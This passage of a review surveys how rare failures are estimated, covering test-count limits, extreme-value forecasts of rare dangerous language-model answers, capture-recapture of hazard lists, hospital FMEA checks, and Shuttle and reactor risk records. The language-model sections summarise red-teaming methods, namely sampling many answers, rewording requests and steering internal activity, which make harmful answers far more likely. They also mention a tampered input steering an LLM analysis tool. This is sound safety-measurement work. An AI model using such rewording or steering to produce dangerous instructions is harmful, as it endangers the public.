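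Emergency systems are easier to test than flight controls because real demands on them are rare, while a simulator can produce demands in quick succession. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 1.3 years of testing could show that a system meets even their strict target, if it receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They add that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, so few could be tested this quickly.

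Ashmore is more optimistic. Establishing a failure probability below one in a million with 99 per cent confidence takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, which one core can run in four hours at 320 tests a second. Testers can even try every possible input to a small program. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off switches has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core computer could check them all within a day. Adding a fourth 8-bit number would increase that to more than a month. Testing remains impractical for software that runs continuously, because establishing a failure probability below one in a million per hour would take 4.61 million hours.

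Evidence gathered before testing can also reduce the number of trials needed. In Littlewood and Wright's calculation, an observer with a suitable starting belief can treat earlier evidence as extra failure-free trials. If a developer's record counts as 2,300 successful demands, the reactor software needs only about 2,300 more. But for a target as strict as one failure in a billion trials, a team able to run ten million would need earlier evidence to account for more than 99 per cent of the required total.

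Mathematical proof is the best candidate for such evidence because it covers every input at once. Ladkin accepts that rigorous logical methods eliminate whole classes of errors, but does not accept that they justify claims of ultra-low failure rates. Proving that a program meets its specification would not have saved Mars Polar Lander, whose software did what the specification required.

### Extrapolating from close calls

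Under the 3/*p* rule, every trial without a failure counts the same, however close the system came to failing. Engineers who measure how close it came can learn more from the same number of trials. They can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, to extrapolate from the closest calls to events nobody has yet seen.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it nearly always refuses may occasionally produce a dangerous answer. The researchers estimated the probability *p* of such an answer for each question, converted it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and ranked the questions by score. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions that exceed a given score falls roughly in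 a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line to the top ten scores and extended it to higher ones.

Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If *p* is that chance, −ln *p* has dropped by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it drops by another third with each further factor of ten, the developer can predict, without having seen a dangerous answer, that one query in 100,000 will have about a one-in-60 chance of producing one.

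Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72 per cent across all settings. The average error on a logarithmic scale was still about fiftyfold, because a minority missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

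These forecasts are useful, but they cover at most three orders of magnitude. Popular models handle billions of queries a day, at least four orders of magnitude more than the largest of these tests used. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they did not check because it would have been too expensive. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users start asking different things.

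Most of their forecasts used the probability of one particular dangerous sentence, because measuring how often a model gives any harmful answer takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Under the 3/*p* rule, ruling out a probability of that size would take 30,000 samples with no harmful answers.

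Angell and colleagues found that checking a single answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer, but to 74 per cent at least once when they drew 10,000 random answers per request. Rewording a request can also greatly change the risk. The model Phi-4 had an estimated five-in-a-trillion chance of answering one request harmfully, and an ordinary rewording raised that chance to about one in 700.

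The researchers also accurately forecast the worst case among new queries, but this was an easy test. They had randomly split 25 rewordings of each request between the queries used for the forecast and the new ones, so nearly every "new" query was a variation on one already used. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters and an automated judge that reliably recognises harmful answers.

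In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave the forecast from Jones and colleagues a harder test. They applied it to real user messages marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum trace one source of such errors to kinds of input too rare to appear in the test set. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about 100. No method of extrapolation can predict these failures if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

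Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its close calls in testing better predict its worst failures. In two artificial tasks, a game with a secret password and a grid with rare traps, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. The method works only if the training set contains the rare kinds of input, so someone must already have thought of them or met them in use.

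## Tests of how many hazards an analysis finds

Any hazard analysis depends on someone thinking of what might go wrong. Researchers have tested how often people do this by comparing the hazard lists that separate teams made for the same system, and by comparing teams' lists with reports of what went wrong in use. The trials are mostly small, and many took place in hospitals.

### Two contractors, one requirement

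Britain's Ministry of Defence paid two companies to work on competing designs for the same equipment, to the same requirements and safety standard. Both companies looked for hazards using HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) used their two hazard lists to estimate how many hazards both companies had missed.

They borrowed capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. A biologist tags 20 animals, releases them and later catches 30. If 15 of the 30 have tags, the first catch apparently included half the population, which must therefore number about 40. For hazards, one team's list serves as the tagged animals and the other team's as the second catch. If the teams list *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

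$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

By the end of the design competition, the two companies had listed 40 and 41 hazards, and an independent safety auditor judged that 35 were on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47, which means the companies found about 85 and 87.5 per cent of the hazards. Together they listed 46 different hazards, which suggests that both missed only about one.

The figures were much lower halfway through, when a different auditor compared lists of 45 and 33 hazards and matched only 22. That implies a total of 67.5 hazards, of which the companies had found 67 and 49 per cent. The analyses had probably improved by the end, but the estimate also depends on which entries the auditor judges to be the same hazard. "Exposure to excessive noise" clearly matches "High audible noise level", but one company's "Human error" corresponded to three separate entries on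 the other's list.

The hazards that only one company listed were not exotic. One company had left out excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation.

### Why capture-recapture flatters the analysts

The formula assumes that the two teams' successes are independent, much as N-version programming assumes independent failures. In practice, some hazards are easier than others for everyone to find.

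Suppose a system has 50 obvious hazards, each of which any team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 50 obscure ones, each of which any team has a 10 per cent chance of finding. Two teams working independently will each list about 50 hazards, and about 41 hazards will be on both lists.

| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the system | 61 | 100 |
| Share found by each team | 82% | 50% |
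| Hazards that both teams missed | 2 | 41 |

Adding 100 hazards that no team could find would not change the estimate. Caseley and colleagues warn of a simpler problem. If one team lists 30 hazards and the other lists 20 of those, the formula gives the first team a perfect score, even though the second team may have made only a cursory search for the easy ones.

Other errors push the estimate up. If a hazard exists in only one company's design, the formula counts it as missed by the other, and the same happens when an auditor fails to recognise a match. But the two companies used the same standard and similar techniques, so they are likely to have missed some of the same hazards. The figure of about 86 per cent is therefore more likely too high than too low.

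### A clinic with at least 190 risks

A trial in London gave a much lower figure. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a service in which pharmacists monitor patients who take warfarin to prevent blood clots. Five staff members spent about six hours on a version of FMEA designed for healthcare. Five others spent two hours on the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step of the work went wrong.

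The FMEA group listed 72 risks and the SWIFT group 61. Only 17 of the SWIFT group's risks fully matched a risk on the FMEA group's list, and another 11 partially matched one. The overlap was no better for serious risks. Of the 12 that the FMEA group rated highest, five had a partial match and none had a full one. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half and estimated that the service had 190 risks. By that estimate, the FMEA group had found 38 per cent of them and the SWIFT group 32 per cent.

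Even 190 is probably too low, because both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which stopped at the boundary of the service. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both lists largely left it out. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the FMEA procedure.

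None of the ten clinic staff had used such a method before, and nine of them said the process needed more time. The defence companies employed experienced safety engineers, and each company spent about 350 hours on its hazard list and related documents. The clinic staff divided their risks more finely, with separate entries for incorrect, incomplete and missing documentation, which makes exact matches rarer. The gap between 86 per cent and about 35 per cent therefore partly reflects differences in effort, experience and how finely people divided the risks.

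### STPA against older methods

Leveson argues that STPA finds hazards that older methods miss. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017) gives this only modest support. In it, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues examined a car system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One of them listed 22 hazards with STPA. Another, who had not seen that list, found 21 with FMEA.

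The two lists shared 13 hazards. Nine others appeared only on the STPA list and eight only on the FMEA list. By the capture-recapture formula, the system had about 36 hazards, and each analyst found roughly 60 per cent of them. As Leveson's theory predicts, only the STPA list had unshared hazards that arose from interactions between components, but these were a small part of the nine. STPA also produced more detailed causes. Because only one analyst used each method, the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the analyst.

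In aviation, STPA has found hazards that the industry's standard process, ARP 4761, omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) cites this comparison but reports no known earlier controlled experiment that compared STPA with FMEA. As at the fertilizer plant, a fair comparison would also count the hazards that the newer method missed.

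In a comparison at three oil and gas plants, HAZOP teams listed 822 possible causes of trouble, about half the 1,682 listed under a rival method called process flow failure modes (PFFM). PFFM is a cross between FMEA and HAZOP in which someone lists possible causes before the team meets. MacGregor, who ran the comparison and describes the method in *Results Matter*, is a consultant who promotes PFFM. Listing more causes does not necessarily mean foreseeing more accidents, and the PFFM lists were also incomplete. At the largest plant, 95 of the HAZOP team's 688 causes had no counterpart in the PFFM review.

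MacGregor's details are more persuasive than the totals. Two of the three HAZOP teams never considered a fire. At one plant, the HAZOP team listed 96 per cent as many causes as the PFFM list did for the first section, but only 20 per cent as many for the last. MacGregor suggests that the team had grown tired or was running out of time. A fresher team using the same method might therefore have found some of the missed causes.

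In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) extends STPA to the most advanced AI systems. The developers' safety frameworks for these systems mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. The analysis is a demonstration and does not measure how many hazards STPA finds. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of Google's services. Google concluded that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but it does not give a success rate without the total number of incidents.

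### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis takes skilled people a lot of time, which language models could reduce. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them to help engineers write STPA's unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool of this kind and found hazards in the tool itself, including model calls that nobody logs and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

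*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on live sensor readings rather than designs. The models almost always noticed when a single reading crossed its safety limit. They gave no precautionary warning when several readings rose together and each stayed just below its limit, which is the kind of interaction that worries accident theorists. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

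Several models could produce lists of hazards that look independent, with little enough effort to make capture-recapture routine. But the coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested often made the same geometrical mistake. Models that miss the same hazards would produce lists that overlap heavily, and the formula would then give an estimate of almost no missed hazards.

### Lists checked against incidents

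Caseley and colleagues report earlier experiments in which Suokas measured how many hazards HAZOP teams found. The teams found 89 per cent of the hazards that anyone in the experiment had found, counting only the kinds that HAZOP looks for. Suokas called this coverage. The teams also found 71 per cent of the hazards in accident reports, which can include hazards that every analyst missed. Suokas called this validity. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

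Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two English hospital teams use FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers then checked three years of incident reports involving those drugs and found that the teams had anticipated 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration. An incident appears to have counted as anticipated if either team listed it. Potts and colleagues note that the two teams had few failures in common, so each would presumably have scored lower alone.

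*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) compared a British cancer centre's list of 36 possible failures in lung radiotherapy with 38 incidents that occurred there over two years. The team had not anticipated 13 of the incidents. Nine of these were delays or problems with appointment times, and two were scans that staff failed to take. Another was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

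Most of the hazards these teams overlooked therefore involved something that failed to happen or happened late. Gilmore and Rowbottom say that their team had concentrated on wrong actions. The teams missed these hazards more because of the questions they asked than because nobody could have foreseen them. HAZOP's guide word "no" prompts a team to consider omissions, and STPA analysts ask what would happen if each command were not given.

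Two other hospital studies give similar totals. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) checked an FMEA of a precise, high-dose form of radiotherapy against 33 near misses. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) uses reports collected at a German hospital for 15 months after an FMEA.

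| Study | Incidents compared | Anticipated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Yang and colleagues | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 | 91 | 68% |

Analysts had anticipated more than half of the incidents in each study, and about two-thirds in the four studies combined. If the claim is that most incidents in use are of a kind analysts never listed, these studies contradict it.

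The analysis missed 13 of the 33 reported near misses, or 39 per cent. Yang and colleagues give a miss rate of 17 per cent because they divide the 13 by all 76 failures on either list, including 43 that nobody had yet reported. The missed events were less severe on average than the failures the team had listed, but an earlier summary of the study, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), notes that three of the 13 were rated severe or critical in the hospital's reporting system.

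### Incidents or kinds of incident

Analysts can anticipate most incidents by identifying a few kinds of failure that happen often. In the German study, the 91 anticipated reports fell under 11 kinds of failure, while the other 42 reports led the hospital to add 16 kinds to its list. The analysts had anticipated only 11 of the 27 kinds, or 41 per cent. Of the 91 anticipated reports, 68 were of one kind, in which a healthy organ was missing from the treatment plan or was wrongly labelled or outlined. Among the 65 reports of all other kinds, the analysts had anticipated 23, or 35 per cent.

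Kornek and colleagues found no significant difference in risk scores between the new kinds of failure and the original ones, so the failures the analysts had missed were not just trivial ones. However, Kornek and colleagues added any failure that might have contributed to a reported event, so they may have counted too many new kinds.

The British cancer centre shows the opposite pattern. Gilmore and Rowbottom's figures imply that the 25 anticipated incidents fell under at least eight kinds, while the 13 missed ones led to only four new entries. But the centre's list was coarse. One entry, "Planner produces undeliverable plan", covered everything from a wrongly placed beam centre to an overcomplicated dose pattern. Broad entries match more incidents but leave engineers with less information about what to fix.

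### How far the hospital results reach

The teams anticipated 13 of the 22 incidents, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 77 per cent. Staff also report only some of the incidents that occur.

The incidents were mostly mild. Those in the antibiotic study caused minor harm or none, and Gilmore and Rowbottom found no reports of harm. A team that anticipates most everyday errors might still miss a fatal combination of events. MacGregor cites a review of 21 major accidents at US industrial sites between 1998 and 2008, in which failure to identify a credible cause during hazard analysis was the most common contributing factor. The analysts in the German hospital, however, did better on the worst incidents. They had anticipated five of the six that affected patients' care but only 17 of 31 near misses, though six incidents are too few to support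 a firm conclusion.

A more serious limitation is that all these hospital services were already running when the teams analysed them. Staff had seen things go wrong for years, and Gilmore and Rowbottom's first draft drew on past risk assessments. In the antibiotic study, the incidents had occurred before the teams met. That timing at least keeps the selection problem from distorting the comparison, because an analysis cannot prevent incidents that have already happened. But analysts of a new kind of system have no such experience and would probably anticipate less.

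### Hazards on the list but near the bottom

A team may list a hazard and then do nothing about it because its score is too low. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team gave "wrong patient treated" the maximum severity of 10, but scored it 2 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection. The product, 40, put it 31st out of 36. An error of less than 5 millimetres in positioning the patient ranked fourth, because it was common and hard to notice.

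Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the scores for severity, frequency and detection. The scores rank failures but do not measure quantities, so a severity of 4 is not twice as bad as a severity of 2. The same one-point change can also have very different effects on the product. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for frequency and 8 for detection has a product of 192, and one more point of severity adds 64. A failure scored 8 for severity, 3 for frequency and 8 for detection also has a product of 192, but one more point of severity adds only 24.

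People also disagree about the scores. When Gilmore and Rowbottom's colleagues separately scored 34 possible failures, half of the failures had at least one score that varied by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The two defence companies gave the same severity to 23 of their 35 shared hazards. For two of the others, one company expected negligible harm and the other a catastrophe. Real differences between the designs, such as more toxic materials in one of them, explained most of the larger gaps.

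Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend replacing the product with a three-digit code that puts severity first. Under that ranking, treating the wrong patient moves into the top ten.

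## Predicted and actual accident rates in spaceflight and nuclear power

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the probability of an accident, so its results can be checked against accident records. A hospital team's hazard score of 40 can't be checked this way because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. Spacecraft and nuclear reactors are good test cases because analysts have calculated their accident rates and nobody overlooks a lost spacecraft or a melted core. Comparing the predicted and actual rates tests whether most of a new system's risk comes from scenarios that analysts left out or rated far too low. NASA's analysts call this unknown or underappreciated risk.

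### The Space Shuttle's recalculated risk

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two crews. *Challenger* broke up during launch in 1986, on the 25th flight, and *Columbia* during its return in 2003. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected most of the estimates below in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The management figure comes from *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*.

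| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement (J. H. Wiggins Co.) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Failure data (R. K. Weatherwax) | about 1 in 35 |
| Before *Challenger* | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs after *Columbia* | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

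Two accidents in 135 flights is one in 68, but with so few accidents the true average could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 in 19 and 1 in 560. That rules out the management figure, under which the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. Even at 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been under 1 per cent. Two losses would be unremarkable at either 1 in 35 or 1 in 131, so the record doesn't show which is closer to the true rate.

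An average also doesn't show how the risk changed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the final Shuttle probabilistic risk assessment, which drew on 30 years of flights, to the vehicle as it stood at important points in its history. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) quotes the resulting estimates of the chance of losing the crew and vehicle, which fell from 1 in 12 for the first flight to 1 in 90 for STS-133 in 2011. Software contributed only a 1 in 600 chance of loss to the first-flight estimate.

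The shuttle's risk fell in steps, with little reduction over the first 25 flights. Redesign after *Challenger* cut it by about 40 per cent. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More debris began to hit the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80 per cent. Changes after *Columbia* reduced it by about 35 per cent.

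If the risk of loss was 1 in 12 per flight, there was only about a 12 per cent chance that the first 24 flights would all avoid a loss.

### Separating known from underrated risk

Benjamin and colleagues used Hamlin's figures to estimate how much of the early risk a good PRA would have caught at the time. In the list of accident scenarios for the first flight, they changed the values for debris striking the orbiter during ascent and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor. They used the much lower values that analysts assigned to these at the end of the programme, as if neither accident had happened. The total risk fell from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42.

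The ratio of the two totals measures the gap. If *P* is the total risk and *P*ₖ the part that analysts would have calculated, then

$$K = \frac{P}{P_k}, \qquad U = 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

where *U* is again the uncaptured share of the risk. For the first flight, *K* is about 3.5. Benjamin and colleagues put it at about 5 just before the *Challenger* flight and about 3 just before the 87th flight, in 1997. Those ratios correspond to uncaptured shares of about 80 and 67 per cent, well over half in both cases.

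The probabilistic risk assessment in this comparison is hypothetical, because nobody carried out a full one in 1981. The closest thing to a check is Weatherwax's 1983 estimate of 1 in 35, which is close to the 1 in 42 that a competent analyst would have estimated without hindsight, according to Benjamin and colleagues' method.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. Hamlin remarks that it is easy to look back after 30 years and point to risks that are now obvious. Analysts also assign high probabilities to past accidents partly because they happened. Suppose analysts correctly list 20 hazards, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the vehicle on any flight. The total risk is 2 per cent, so 100 flights will produce about two accidents. If each comes from a different hazard, someone looking back may rate those two hazards at one in 100 each, which raises the total to 3.8 per cent. If they then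 set both close to zero, as if engineers had fixed them, the total falls to 1.8 per cent. *K* is about 2, so half the risk appears to have been underrated even though the original list and its probabilities were correct.

A ratio of 5 is harder to attribute to chance, and separate evidence suggests that the hazard to *Challenger* was serious. Hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a booster rocket and struck the external tank. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing anomalies in the boosters on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. It also lists nine flights before the *Columbia* accident with significant heat shield damage, including a burn-through in 1985.

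### Hazards that NASA knew about

Before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter, but they learned from operation how likely such accidents were. Benjamin and colleagues classify both accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. They blame overconfidence after earlier successes and poor checking of the models, particularly the one that predicted what foam would do to the wing's leading edge.

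*The Challenger tragedy* argues that NASA gave up quantitative risk analysis during Apollo, when the risk estimates were alarmingly high, and avoided it while designing the Shuttle. According to *Space Shuttle*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the National Research Council concluded after the *Challenger* accident that NASA relied too heavily on qualitative assessments and recommended methods such as probabilistic risk assessment. On this reading, the early Shuttle shows what happens without quantitative analysis more than it shows what such analysis misses.

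The first probabilistic risk assessments were also too optimistic. Williams, Ross and Nieberding point out in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that studies done a dozen or more years after the first Shuttle launch, and after the loss of *Challenger*, still gave failure probabilities many times lower than the recalculated ones. Part of the reason is that the assessments left out some hazards. The National Academies noted that the 1 in 131 estimate excluded meteoroids and orbital debris, and that adding NASA's maximum allowance for them raised the risk to 1 in 84.

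Williams and colleagues attribute much of the optimism in these predictions to the omission of human causes. They reviewed more than 50 failures and serious incidents, about half of them involving launch vehicles, and found that human mistakes were the dominant root cause and hardware failure a minor one. Most reliability calculations, however, start from component failure rates. The finding depends on expert judgement about what counts as a root cause, and almost any broken part can be traced to someone who designed, built or inspected it.

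### New rockets compared with old ones

Uncrewed rockets fail often enough to give better statistics. Benjamin and colleagues tabulated 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of these systems flew at least five times, and 21 of their 75 earliest launches (the first five of each) failed, or 28 per cent. About 7 per cent of all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems up to 1999 failed.

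The fourfold difference slightly overstates the improvement in later launches, because a single Russian family, Soyuz and Molniya, accounts for 43 per cent of the launches. If each system counts equally and the later figure excludes the first five launches, about 9 per cent of later launches failed, and the early failure rate was about three times that. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the *Challenger* commission, had noticed the same pattern. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), he cites 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or one in 24, and adds that this total includes early errors that engineers found and fixed in the first few flights.

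This is reliability growth, and Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve to it. For a system's *n*th flight, the total probability of loss is roughly

$$P(n) = P_0\,e^{-0.018n}$$

where *P*₀ is the starting risk. They estimated it at 0.72 for Soyuz and Molniya, 0.43 for the American Atlas, 0.36 for Delta and 0.13 for the Shuttle. Since ln 2 divided by 0.018 is about 39, the risk halves roughly every 40 flights whatever the starting point. After 125 flights it has fallen by about nine-tenths. Benjamin and colleagues explain the common rate by a common policy, which is that every programme investigates a failure and removes its cause.

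The curve fits the Shuttle least well. It implies that the risk fell by more than a third over the first 25 flights, whereas Hamlin found hardly any improvement. Engineers have to keep making repairs to an uncrewed rocket that fails every third launch, but the Shuttle's main hazards went unrepaired until one of them killed a crew. The curve also starts at 13 per cent, above Hamlin's 1 in 12 (about 8 per cent), and predicts about six losses over the first 120 flights, when the Shuttle had two. If the curve were right, the chance of two or fewer losses would be only about one in 20, so it probably overstates the early risk.

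Engineers may have foreseen some of a new rocket's excess early failures and launched anyway because the schedule came first, so the excess doesn't directly measure what analysis missed. The launch record doesn't show which failures they foresaw. Most of these programmes had no PRA, and the earliest certainly had none, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from the failure record itself, by separating the steep early fall in the failure rate from the slower decline that followed. On that basis, *K* was about 10 for Soyuz and Molniya, which Soviet engineers developed under extreme time pressure, and about 3 for Atlas.

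### Delta and inherited experience

The American Delta rocket is the exception. Its engineers started with an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed on five of ten launches in its first year. Delta's first launch also failed, but the next four succeeded. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that Delta's total risk at the start was about equal to its known risk. They estimate that *K* was about 1 and *U* was close to zero.

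Delta shows that a new system need not begin with a large hidden risk. But its designers learned about many of the failures from the operation of Thor, the previous rocket, so Delta does not show that they could foresee failures on paper.

Benjamin and colleagues use these cases to derive a rule for how much unknown risk to add to a calculated figure. For a system like Delta, developed without much time pressure or new technology, they suggest adding about as much as the known risk. This is surprisingly cautious, since they say Delta had almost no excess risk. They suggest adding twice the known risk for a programme like Atlas, four times for one like the Shuttle, and up to nine times for one like Soyuz. If NASA accepts a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew on a first flight, a Shuttle-like programme would need a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 500.

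Four rocket programmes supplied most of the evidence for these categories, so they have not been tested on independent cases. Benjamin and colleagues find similar ratios elsewhere if they assume that better technology accounts for a factor of two. Early failure rates for hydro-mechanical devices were up to 12 times the mature rates, which gives a *K* of about 6. For US Army systems such as helicopters and missiles, they were up to six times the mature rates, which gives a *K* of about 3. For complex systems with little or no operating experience, Benjamin and colleagues consider an unknown risk of four times the known risk typical, which would put 80 per cent of the risk outside the analysis.

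### Counting reactor accidents

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. It added up the estimated frequencies of the accident sequences it had identified and predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had accumulated 15,080 reactor-years and, by Benjamin and colleagues' count, three core melts: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

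The answer depends heavily on which accidents are counted. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a worldwide total of three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima count as one event or three. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) started with eight reported core melts and excluded four in military, research or experimental reactors. That left the three well-known accidents and one in a British power reactor in 1967. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) include longer lists by the physicist Thomas Cochran in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report. The last column below gives the chance of seeing at least the number of accidents in each count if the 1975 figure were correct and the accidents were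 independent.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | One accident per | Chance if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,080 | 5,000 reactor-years | 4% |
| The same, plus the British power reactor | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 | 0.7% |
| Cochran's shorter list, Fukushima as three | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 | 0.015% |
| All eight reported core melts, Fukushima as one | 8 | 14,766 | 1,800 | about one in a million |
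| Cochran's longest list, Fukushima as three | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 | less than one in a billion |

Chance could plausibly explain three accidents but not eight. However, the count of eight includes accidents in military and research reactors, whose operating years are missing from the total. Counting Fukushima three times also treats accidents caused by one tsunami as independent. Even Rose and Sweeting's count of four accidents leaves a wide range of possible rates, from one accident per 1,400 reactor-years to one per 13,500.

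The observed accident rate also depends on the period chosen. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues therefore say that the total risk in 1975 was four to ten times the prediction. A period that ends just after the second accident makes the rate look high, so the lower end of that range is the safer estimate.

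*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) uses Bayesian methods and finds that the accident record rules out the industry's probabilistic risk assessment results at a very high level of confidence. It also finds that no reasonable assumption about how safety standards vary between regions or over time would change this conclusion. Raju adds that the industry's position on accident liability suggests it has reached the same conclusion. This argument is weak, since a company might refuse unlimited liability for a disaster it sincerely considers very unlikely.

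### What the 1975 study left out

Benjamin and colleagues also asked whether the Reactor Safety Study had covered each of the three accidents. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the study had left out of its estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk, which gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's estimate of one in 20,000. On this account, the calculation was roughly right for the scenarios it included.

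Siu and colleagues note that the 1975 study did not estimate the likelihood of core damage from external events, notably earthquakes, or from fires and floods inside the plant. An earthquake and a tsunami caused the Fukushima accident, so the study's one-in-20,000 figure did not cover it. The figure did not cover the other two accidents either.

Studies of US plants in the mid-1990s had a wider scope that included fires, floods and earthquakes. They implied an average of about one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, twice the 1975 estimate. At that rate, 1.5 accidents would be expected in the world's 15,080 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 19 per cent. The three accidents that occurred are therefore compatible with these studies, though the analysts had the advantage of knowing about Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

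### The defence of PRA

Siu and colleagues wrote their report partly to answer critics who, after Fukushima, had compared the results of probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) with worldwide accident rates. They argue that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as "exchangeable", as if they had the same design, site and operators and never changed. Calculated risks for US plants differ by more than a factor of ten, and engineers have repeatedly modified the plants in response to both accidents and PRAs. An accident at a Soviet reactor in 1986 is therefore weak evidence about the risk at an American one in 2016.

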